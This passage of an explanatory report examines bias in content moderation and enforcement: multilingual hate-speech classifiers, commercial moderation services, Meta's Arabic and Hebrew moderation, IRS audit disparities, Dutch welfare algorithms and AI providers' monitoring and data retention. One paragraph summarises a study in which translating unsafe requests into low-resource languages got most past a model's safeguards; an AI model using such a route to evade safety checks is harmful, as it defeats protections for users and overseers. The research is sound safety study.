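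Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system separates hateful messages from harmless ones, whatever the threshold. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect system 1. Across nine of the languages, the small Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65, and both the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard averaged 0.81. In Arabic, the small model scored 0.55 and the two larger ones 0.59. In romanised Hindi, all three scored 0.54. The larger Qwen3Guard missed more of the hate in these two languages than the small one did.

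So better models widened the gap between languages. Adding a language to the training data doesn't seem to be enough to close it, since PolyGuard's developers trained it on all eleven. Native speakers could judge the messages well. Individually, they scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, on a measure comparable to the AUC. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators labelled 55% of the harmless messages hateful.

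The clearest example of a classifier making both kinds of error in one language is PolyGuard in Arabic. It flagged 69% of harmless Arabic messages, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of the hate, nearly three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. But it flagged at least 57% of harmless messages in every language, and the spread in that rate between its best and worst languages was no larger than chance would produce. Arabic speakers certainly got less protection from PolyGuard, but it is less clear whether they also got more false flags than others.

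Two of the three researchers founded Tuteliq, a company that develops detection systems of the kind their paper recommends, and the third advises it. That gives them a reason to make existing systems look bad, though they published their code and used public data. Gaps may be larger in low-resource languages, since none of the eleven languages tested is truly low-resource. The test may also overstate the gaps, because it used the guard models to judge hate speech, while their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot.

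### Commercial services and reclaimed slurs

Companies also sell or give away moderation services that score or flag the comments a website sends them. Hartmann and colleagues audited five of these services in 2024, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Perspective, which a Google subsidiary runs. They used four English-language datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

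The same service could flag too much of one kind of text and too little of another. On short posts with explicit language, OpenAI's service flagged 41% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. On a dataset of subtler, mostly machine-written statements, it flagged only 6% of the harmless statements but missed 33% of the hateful ones. On a third dataset, which focused on stereotypes, it flagged 9% of the harmless text and missed 53% of the hateful text.

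Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for majority groups with terms for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Most minority terms raised the hate score. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. Some of its apparent errors may be labeling mistakes in the datasets. When two of the researchers reread a sample of these errors, they judged that 10% of the apparent false flags were hateful and 12% of the apparent missed hate was harmless, and they were unsure about many others.

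In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) ran a similar audit that is closer to how people use chatbots. Besides online comments, they used plot summaries of films and television shows, and treated a summary as harmless if the film or show was rated suitable for teenagers. They tested five systems, including OpenAI's moderation service and Claude instructed to act as a moderator. For each group, they divided the false-flag rate for texts about that group by the rate for all texts.

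Nearly every group in the study, including white people and men, had a ratio above 1. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. On online comments, OpenAI's worst ratio was 2.2, for texts about non-Christians, and Claude's was 2.0, for texts about white people. On plot summaries and other longer texts, both had their worst ratios for texts about men, at 5.1 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Claude. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. The systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christians as hateful. They also flagged violence in television plots.

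These audits measure errors on texts *about* a group, but providers ban the people who *write* the texts. Those writers belong to the group when they are writing about their own lives, but a straight novelist with gay characters would face the same risk as a gay novelist who wrote the same book. To find out whether gay users were wrongly flagged more often, a provider would have to look at accounts.

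Reclaimed slurs, which a targeted community has taken back as terms of pride or affection, are even harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. Four of the models were moderation systems, including OpenAI's, and four were general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

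The models' agreement with the community's majority was close to chance, between −0.10 and 0.30 overall on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur against Black people, for which nearly all scored below zero. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only two models did better, both after being given extra definitions. WildGuard, a moderation model for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

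Part of this gap comes from missing information. The annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the group, while the models' basic instructions did not mention the author. When Chance and Chang added that assumption and definitions to the instructions, several models improved and two got worse. An AI provider has the rest of the conversation and the account's history, which might help, but few users tell a chatbot their race or sexuality before quoting a post.

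### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

The best-documented case on a real platform concerns Meta. When fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published its findings the following year (BSR, 2022).

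BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages. Arabic had more wrongful removals, even after adjusting for the numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, while Hebrew had more violations that Meta left up. Meta's own systems also detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's policies, which reflect American law on terrorist organisations, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

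So Arabic speakers faced both problems from the earlier examples, more monitoring and more misreading. BSR suggested several possible causes for Meta to investigate. The classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because it is less common and because the reviewers who labelled the training data often lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers were likely to know the context.

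The number of cases rose up to tenfold on peak days, and Meta's staff told BSR that the company also had too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, but not for other languages such as Arabic and Hebrew.

Wrongful removals counted as strikes against the account, which could make its posts harder to find. The strikes stayed unless the user appealed. Under a strike system, a small difference in error rates can become a large difference in how many users are punished. Suppose a platform restricts an account after three strikes, each user writes 100 harmless posts, and mistakes fall at random. If the classifier wrongly removes 1% of posts, about 8% of users will reach three strikes. At 2%, about 32% will, four times as many.

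Some errors came from people rather than classifiers. A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Part of the gap also came from the rules themselves. Meta restricts praise of groups that the United States lists as terrorist organisations, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break this rule, which carries steep penalties, when they talked about politics. BSR found no sign of intentional bias, but it did find unintentional bias, meaning that Meta's policies and processes affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It had no data on how often users of each language broke the rules, so it couldn't work out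 how much of the gap reflected real differences in rule-breaking.

Meta said it would carry out ten of the 21 recommendations, partly carry out four, study six more and reject one, according to *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022). It added that this response did not mean it accepted the findings. Meta later launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, according to a letter in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*. A group of civil society organisations still called the company's action insufficient in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

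In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already following before the review. In November 2024, more than two years after the review, it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta also dropped proposals to explain strikes more specifically and to track how much hate speech targets each group. Without that tracking, Meta will find it harder to tell which groups its classifiers fail to protect.

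Meta has used different thresholds for different places. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, it lowered the score at which its filters acted on the region's comments from 80% to 40%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. When violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, it lowered the threshold there to 25%. A spokesperson said that more comments from there broke the rules. Muslim employees objected because Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, a Wall Street Journal reporter says in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023).

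Even if the spokesperson was right, the change hurt innocent users. If a score was the probability that a comment broke the rules, as it seemed to be, a comment that just reached 25% had a three in four chance of being harmless. And if the classifiers were weaker on Palestinian Arabic, as BSR had suspected, the lowest threshold applied where the scores were least reliable.

### From hate speech to chatbot requests

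AI providers' classifiers mostly judge what users ask a model to do, and many of the rules they enforce have little to do with hate speech. A malware classifier can look at the code, which is much the same whatever language the user speaks. Language matters more for scams and grooming, but Sabadin and colleagues found no study that measures, across languages, how well systems distinguish these harms from similar but harmless content.

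Providers may also have much better classifiers than the ones in these tests. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, which are far more capable than an eight-billion-parameter guard model. But using a small model to screen everything first could reintroduce the same weaknesses.

If providers' classifiers resemble the Qwen3Guard models, they would miss more violations in poorly served languages without falsely flagging more of the people who use them. Hit rates, the share of flags that are correct, would then be misleading. Suppose 1% of accounts in two groups break the rules and the false-flag rate is 0.5% in both. If the classifier catches 91% of violators in English and 23% in romanised Hindi, as the larger Qwen3Guard did with implicit hate, 65% of the English flags will be correct but only 32% of the Hindi ones. A provider might conclude that it was flagging Hindi speakers too readily,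 when the problem was that it missed three quarters of the violators in that group.

In a 2023 experiment cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which raised the share that got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer models may do far better. The experiment tested what the model would answer, but a monitoring classifier also needs to recognise harm in the user's language.

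The most direct evidence from a provider comes from Anthropic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that groups similar conversations on Claude.ai and summarises them, so staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. To check the company's safety classifiers, the researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and compared these ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged each group of conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

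Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application, perhaps because these documents are full of personal details and Anthropic bans using Claude to track or target people. They also flagged harmless questions about security and network programming, choosing profile pictures, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. But they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group that Tamkin and colleagues labelled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

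The study judges the classifiers against the Claude model's ratings, so it can't detect mistakes they share, such as misreading a dialect in the same way. The findings are also two years old, and Anthropic was looking for classifier errors so that it could fix them. Tamkin and colleagues also said that Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groupings alone.

Topic errors can still lead a classifier to wrongly flag some groups more than others. A student who asks about network scanning every day would get far more false flags than a classmate who studies history, though discussions of discrimination don't usually cover groups like security students and job seekers. Topics also vary by language. Tamkin and colleagues found, for example, that some topics, including anime and manga, were more common in Claude conversations in languages other than English. If a classifier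 confused manga plots with real violence, it might flag Japanese speakers more often even though it read Japanese perfectly well.

Clio records each conversation's language, so Anthropic could check for this by comparing flag rates with concern ratings for each language as well as each topic, ideally with native speakers rating a sample. It is unclear whether any AI provider has published its classifiers' error rates by language.

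### What might reduce the gaps

Setting a separate threshold for each language is the easiest remedy, and it works when a classifier ranks messages well but its scores run too high or too low. On the dataset of subtle hate, for example, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless texts and missed 75% of hateful ones, yet its AUC was 0.83. A lower threshold would have caught much more hate with a modest number of extra false flags. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies give their customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

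Adjusting the threshold won't fix a classifier that can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with the same spread. To catch 80% of the harmful messages, a system with an AUC of 0.81 must flag about 34% of the harmless messages that resemble them. With an AUC of 0.54, as in romanised Hindi, it must flag about 76%. As the Meta case shows, a company can use local thresholds to increase scrutiny of a group as easily as to correct for its classifier's mistakes.

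Better labels are a more promising answer for these languages. Native speakers could separate the Arabic messages with a score of 0.86, so the messages contain the information a classifier needs, and people who know the language can label them. But hiring native speakers is not enough if they must follow rules that misdescribe their community. Wisniak points out that companies increasingly outsource labelling to workers in poorer countries, while small, culturally similar groups in places like Silicon Valley still write the guidelines. Native speakers also disagree with each other, as the French results show, so a provider would have to decide whose judgment to use.

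Explaining a community's usage in the classifier's instructions is quicker but seems to help less. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's combined score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1, but it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts. Its average estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This is a reason to measure both kinds of error after every fix, as Sabadin and colleagues also recommend.

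Human reviewers who know the language help with missed harm only if the provider also sends them some unflagged conversations.

A provider can also limit the damage while its classifier is still poor. After October 2023, Meta was automatically removing copies of videos it had already judged to break its rules. It stopped counting these removals as strikes because it worried about wrongly suspending people who shared the videos, according to an Oversight Board decision hosted on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. An AI provider could do the same in languages where it has not measured its false-flag rate, by letting a flag block one reply but not count towards a ban until someone who reads the language has checked it. Some repeat offenders would keep their accounts for longer, which may be acceptable for spam but much less so for bomb-making.

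## What tax and welfare fraud detection shows about choosing whom to investigate

Even if a provider's classifier were equally accurate for every group, its staff could investigate only some of the accounts it flagged. Tax offices and welfare agencies can't investigate everyone either, so they use software to pick the cases that look most worth the effort. Someone has to choose the software's target, meaning what it should look for. For example, a tax office might target the largest unpaid sums or the returns most likely to contain a mistake.

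The target an agency sets for its software can lead it to investigate one group far more than another, even if the software has no data on who belongs to which group. The best evidence comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority.

### The gap in American tax audits

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and its software does not use race to choose whom to audit. Yet *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study covered about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000, and found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

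The researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. The method compares how common each of these is among Black people and among others, then combines the results. It assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is probably not quite true. Still, the probabilities generally agreed with the race that voters in North Carolina had reported when they registered.

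Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the gap in two ways. The first counts someone with a 30% probability of being Black as three tenths of a Black taxpayer and seven tenths of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second fits a straight line to audit rates across these probabilities and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%, which gave a gap of 1.34 points. When they matched 2.5 million taxpayers to the North Carolina voter records, the first method understated the gap and the second overstated it, so the true figure is probably between the two.

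Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit that the IRS pays to low- and middle-income workers even if they owe no tax. The IRS audited 1.44% of the people who claimed it, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers.

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Over 70% of the gap arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, about 3.0% compared with 1.04%. These shares depend on how one splits up the gap, and other reasonable methods put the second share anywhere from 32% to 83%. In percentage points, the gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents, usually children, at more than four points.

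The IRS conducts most of these audits by mail. It asks for documents, usually holds back the refund while it waits, and generally refuses the credit if the claimant doesn't reply. Failing to reply doesn't prove that someone was ineligible, and it is more common among Black taxpayers. If the IRS counted every unanswered letter as a confirmed violation, its records would make Black claimants look less honest than they are.

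### How the target changes who is selected

Larger underpayments by Black claimants do not fully explain the gap. Elzayn and colleagues used about 72,000 audits from an IRS research programme that picks returns at random and examines them almost line by line. They found that Black claimants tended to underpay more, but among people who had underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

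Next, the researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing 1.45% of the credit's claimants to audit. The simulations targeted either underpaid tax from any cause or only overclaimed refundable credits. For each target, the researchers tested a perfect version based on the actual audit results and a realistic version based on predictions from the return and other IRS records.

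| How the audits are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpaid tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| All underpaid tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

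The IRS would audit Black claimants more than twice as often as other claimants if it chose audits to find wrongly claimed credits, but less often than others if it chose them to find all underpaid tax.

The two targets pick out different kinds of misreporting. To claim a child for the credit, a taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. Someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependent, and suggested that lower marriage rates among Black Americans were part of the reason. These errors lead to large overclaims of credits, but the credit has a maximum ($6,143 in 2014). Hidden business income has no such limit. Some people conceal so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit, and those who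 conceal the most are disproportionately not Black.

The evidence that the IRS targeted refundable credits is strong but indirect, because Elzayn and colleagues could not publish the confidential details of its main selection program, the Dependent Database. Government documents describe the program as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for these credits, and the simulated credit model produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the real gap of 1.96. The emphasis on the Earned Income Tax Credit goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept its funding in return for stricter enforcement. Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underpayment.

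The IRS could not have discovered this by checking how often its audits found a problem. In the simulations, 89% of the returns chosen by the predicted credit model contained some underpayment, as did 90% of those chosen by the model that predicted all underpaid tax. Yet the first model audits Black claimants 2.6 times as often as other claimants, and the second about a quarter as often.

### Other explanations and the cost of changing the target

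An agency must also choose whether to predict the size of an error or the chance that there is one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) showed that this choice affects which income groups the IRS audits. It doesn't explain the racial gap, which depended more on the kind of error the IRS was looking for. When Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict whether a return was wrong by more than $100, the gap became smaller for the model that looked for credit errors, but the model for all underpaid tax selected relatively more Black claimants than before.

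Prediction errors explain part of the gap. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points, compared with 1.75 points for the realistic version. Among claimants whom the perfect search would not have selected, the realistic one selected about 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others.

One likely cause is missing data. The IRS uses birth records to check whether claimants are related to the children they claim. The father's social security number was missing for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of others, so the IRS may find it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to claim his child. The researchers retrained their model without six of its most important inputs, which were unevenly distributed by race. The new model found about as much underpaid tax, and the gap shrank substantially. The IRS might not get the same result from its own program,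 but the experiment shows that reducing a gap doesn't always mean catching fewer violations.

If the IRS switched from targeting predicted overclaims to targeting all underpaid tax, claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of the audits. Auditing one of these claimants cost about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants, so the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. It would also find about $4,200 more, and Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the switch would pay for itself many times over.

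That holds only if the IRS can hire more auditors. On the study's averages, auditors find nearly $180 per dollar of staff time with the credit target and about $30 with the other. An agency with a fixed budget would have to do about a tenth as many audits after the switch. It could make up some of the difference by picking the largest cases, but it would probably still find less in total. So an agency short of staff has a reason to keep auditing poor people by post, even if nobody in it wants to treat them worse.

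The credit target has some justification too. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that 26.5% of the money the IRS paid out in refundable credits in 2025, about $28.1 billion, was improper. Improper payments include honest mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure fraud, but a government could reasonably want to reduce them. Elzayn and colleagues also note that policymakers may care about other aims, such as deterring cheating or leaving honest taxpayers alone. Their study shows how each choice affects the racial gap, but not which choice is right.

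### What the IRS did next

In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In September the IRS (2023) said its own research had broadly confirmed them. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits, and it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also blamed dishonest tax preparers, who disproportionately serve low-income and non-white taxpayers and those with limited English.

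The IRS has always denied treating people differently by race. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* quotes its deputy commissioner as writing that the agency "does not and will not consider race" when it selects cases. As far as anyone knows, this is true, and the study did not claim that the IRS considers race.

He was responding to an April 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that some of the risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. It also found that the IRS judged the program mainly by the share of audits that changed nothing, which is 100 percent minus the hit rate.

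Audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit did fall. The IRS division that handles most of them started 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53%, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS. The division more than doubled its other audits, to 160,107.

Auditing fewer people narrows the gap in audit rates between groups but doesn't make selection fairer. If the IRS cut audits by 53% and still chose people in the same way, the audit rate would fall from 3.0% to about 1.4% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.5% for other claimants. The gap would shrink from about two percentage points to less than one, but a Black claimant would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

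It is less clear whether selection has become fairer. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots. One would test a machine-learning model as a possible alternative to the Dependent Database. The other would look for false business expenses among people claiming refundable credits, partly to test whether auditing more complex returns finds more money and reduces the gap. The agency also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, but many fathers' numbers were still missing, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers.

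TIGTA criticised the IRS for not setting a measurable goal to reduce the gap. The IRS replied that people who break the rules to a similar degree should face a similar risk of audit, and agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Outside advisers on a subcommittee had told the Treasury Department (2024) that they could not yet judge whether the changes would work.

Staffing has since become a larger problem. The IRS lost thousands of auditors and other employees, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The staff losses make expensive audits of business income harder to carry out. In September 2026, audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026).

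### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

Unlike the IRS, which never used race, the Dutch tax authority used nationality to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they qualified. During the 2010s the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families, most of them from migrant backgrounds, of cheating (Global Voices' *Undertones*, 2023).

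The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to decide which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. In 2020 the Dutch privacy regulator found that the model had unlawfully discriminated by using whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. The authority had also used nationality to look for organised fraud, and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it needed them. The regulator later fined it €2.75 million.

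The authority had one legitimate reason to ask about nationality, because foreign parents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But it could have checked this for each applicant without treating foreign nationality as a sign of fraud.

The risk model was only part of the scandal. In one case, fraud investigators stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents because they all used the same childminding agency. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as not paying part of their own share of the costs, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month.

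The official reports did not compare the families' treatment with that of similar Dutch families, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the nationality indicator. But the scandal shows that even a modest bias in selection can do great harm when an agency treats everyone it selects as a probable cheat and punishes small errors severely.

The American study suggests that removing the nationality field, though an obvious first step, might not have been enough, because other facts about a family can indicate its background.

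### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which scored applications for social assistance and picked out those that might need further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register at Overheid.nl, the model learned from historical data, used 15 data points about each applicant, and sent the applications it selected to an employee to check. None of the 15 were supposed to be sensitive traits such as nationality. The city also chose a type of model that lets people see how much each data point adds to a score.

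The model was still biased in testing. A consultant named Mark says in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others.

Suppose a city reweights 200 past investigations, half of them of migrants, in which investigators found a problem in 60 of the migrants' cases and 40 of the others. If problems were equally common in both groups, each group would have 50. The city therefore counts each migrant's case with a problem as 50/60, or 0.83, of a case, and each one without a problem as 50/40, or 1.25 cases. For everyone else, a case with a problem counts as 1.25 and a case without one as 0.83. Problems now make up half of each group's weighted cases, so the model is less likely to learn to treat facts associated with being a migrant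 as warning signs. This is the standard method, but it is unclear whether Amsterdam followed it exactly.

Reweighting can balance the past cases only for the traits someone thought to check, and it can't show which past investigations reached the wrong conclusion. New applicants may also differ from the people in the old records.

Before the live pilot, the city's register entry listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach, citing an analysis of bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other traits. In 2023 the city tried the system on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project. The model the city started with had instead been unfair to men. The pilot also showed that the system did not work well enough to justify its use, and the city abandoned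 it.

Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, wrote about the city's welfare fraud model with Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Outsiders could check the model because the city answered a public records request by giving the journalists several versions of it and data on how it had scored real applicants. Amsterdam's failure is better documented than most agencies' successes, so it is easy to judge the city more harshly than cities that never tested their models.

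Rotterdam had also used a welfare fraud model. It shared the model's basic structure with journalists and accidentally sent them the training data as well. By changing one fact about a person at a time, the journalists found that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. Global Voices reported that other Dutch authorities have refused requests for this kind of information, citing privacy and intellectual property. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists published their findings.

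### What carries over to AI providers

AI providers, like tax offices, probably have far fewer reviewers than suspicious accounts, so they also have to choose a goal for their reviews. Suppose a provider can review 1,000 accounts and its classifier has flagged 2,000. Half are flagged as petty spam, and 90% of those flags are correct. The other half are flagged as investment scams, and 60% of those are correct. The provider will review only the spam if it wants to confirm as many violations as possible, and only the scams if it wants to prevent the most harm. If most of the suspected spammers live in one country and most of the suspected scammers in another, the goal determines which country's users get reviewed, even though the provider never looked at anyone's country.

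In this example, the spam target has the better hit rate, which is one reason a provider might choose it without thinking much about the alternatives. Another reason is that spam takes little work to confirm, like a missing document in a postal audit, while a scam may take an investigator hours to piece together.

Tax offices have an advantage because they can compare errors in dollars. There is no common unit for comparing phishing emails with questions about nerve agents, so an AI provider has to decide how much each kind of harm matters. This makes it harder for outsiders or the provider itself to show whether it has chosen the right target.

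As with predictive policing, a provider's records of past bans can carry forward its earlier choices about whom to investigate. Counting a ban as a confirmed violation because the user didn't appeal would also repeat the problem with unanswered IRS letters. Many wrongly banned users may never appeal, perhaps because they don't read English well or have opened an account with a competitor.

No AI provider is known to have people review randomly chosen accounts in depth, as the IRS does with tax returns. Anthropic has run its Clio tool on a random sample of conversations, but a Claude model judged each conversation separately. Without something like the IRS's random audits, nobody could repeat the simulations in the table above for an AI provider, because nobody would know what the unexamined accounts contained.

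A banned user can lose their work or their saved conversations, but a ban doesn't usually leave a family owing thousands of euros, so the Dutch scandal is a poor guide to how much harm a wrongful ban does. On the other hand, a taxpayer under audit normally gets a chance to send documents before the IRS decides, while a banned user may learn of the accusation only after losing the account.

Finally, AI providers face organised opponents who adapt quickly. Tax cheats adapt too, which is why the IRS keeps its selection rules secret, but a taxpayer generally files once a year under one social security number. A scam operation can open hundreds of accounts, see which ones get banned, and change its methods the same week. Providers therefore have a stronger reason to keep their rules secret and to change targets often. The gap in IRS audits was similar across returns from 2010 to 2018, but a gap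 in an AI provider's bans could appear or disappear within months, so a study of it would go out of date much faster.

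## Which products and threats AI providers watch most closely

An AI provider partly decides whose use it will examine when it sells the product, because the contract determines how much of a customer's text the provider keeps and who may read it. A request from a personal account can reach a human reviewer when the same request from a bank might not.

### What providers can see in each product

Developers and companies often use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Some also have zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. The table compares the customer arrangements described by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud.

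| How the customer gets the model | Text available for monitoring over time | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Prompts, answers and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | None, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Software checks each request on arrival, and staff review only those images |
| The same, with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers, in storage the customer controls | OpenAI's software and the customer's staff |
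| Anthropic's most capable models, business customers | Prompts and answers for 30 days, or longer if flagged | Anthropic, which logs each time a reviewer opens them |
| The same, with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Prompts and answers, in the customer's own cloud account | Anthropic's software and the customer's staff |
| OpenAI's models from Microsoft, standard terms | A sample, if software finds signs of abuse | Microsoft's AI models, then its staff if necessary, but not OpenAI |
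| The same, with modified abuse monitoring | None | Microsoft's software, as each request arrives |

Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's personal plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. If a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to hurt someone, the conversation goes to a small team that can ban the account. The team may also refer an imminent threat to the police, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*.

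Companies have good reasons to want more privacy. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain staff are allowed to read. A company that lets a new vendor hold such data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains.

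A provider that keeps none of its customers' text can't connect the parts of an attack that someone has split across many sessions and accounts. It will also struggle to notice that a thief is using a customer's stolen login. For these reasons, Anthropic began keeping business customers' text for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 model. Many regulated companies found that hard to accept, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a compromise. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, but the flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

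Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and discussed it with every American bank classed as systemically important worldwide. For the months until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention and without the monitoring across sessions that Anthropic had said was needed.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which is similar but gives OpenAI a clearer role in enforcement. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act. The customer can then check its own records and choose what to share in an appeal. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what happens if a customer ignores a flag.

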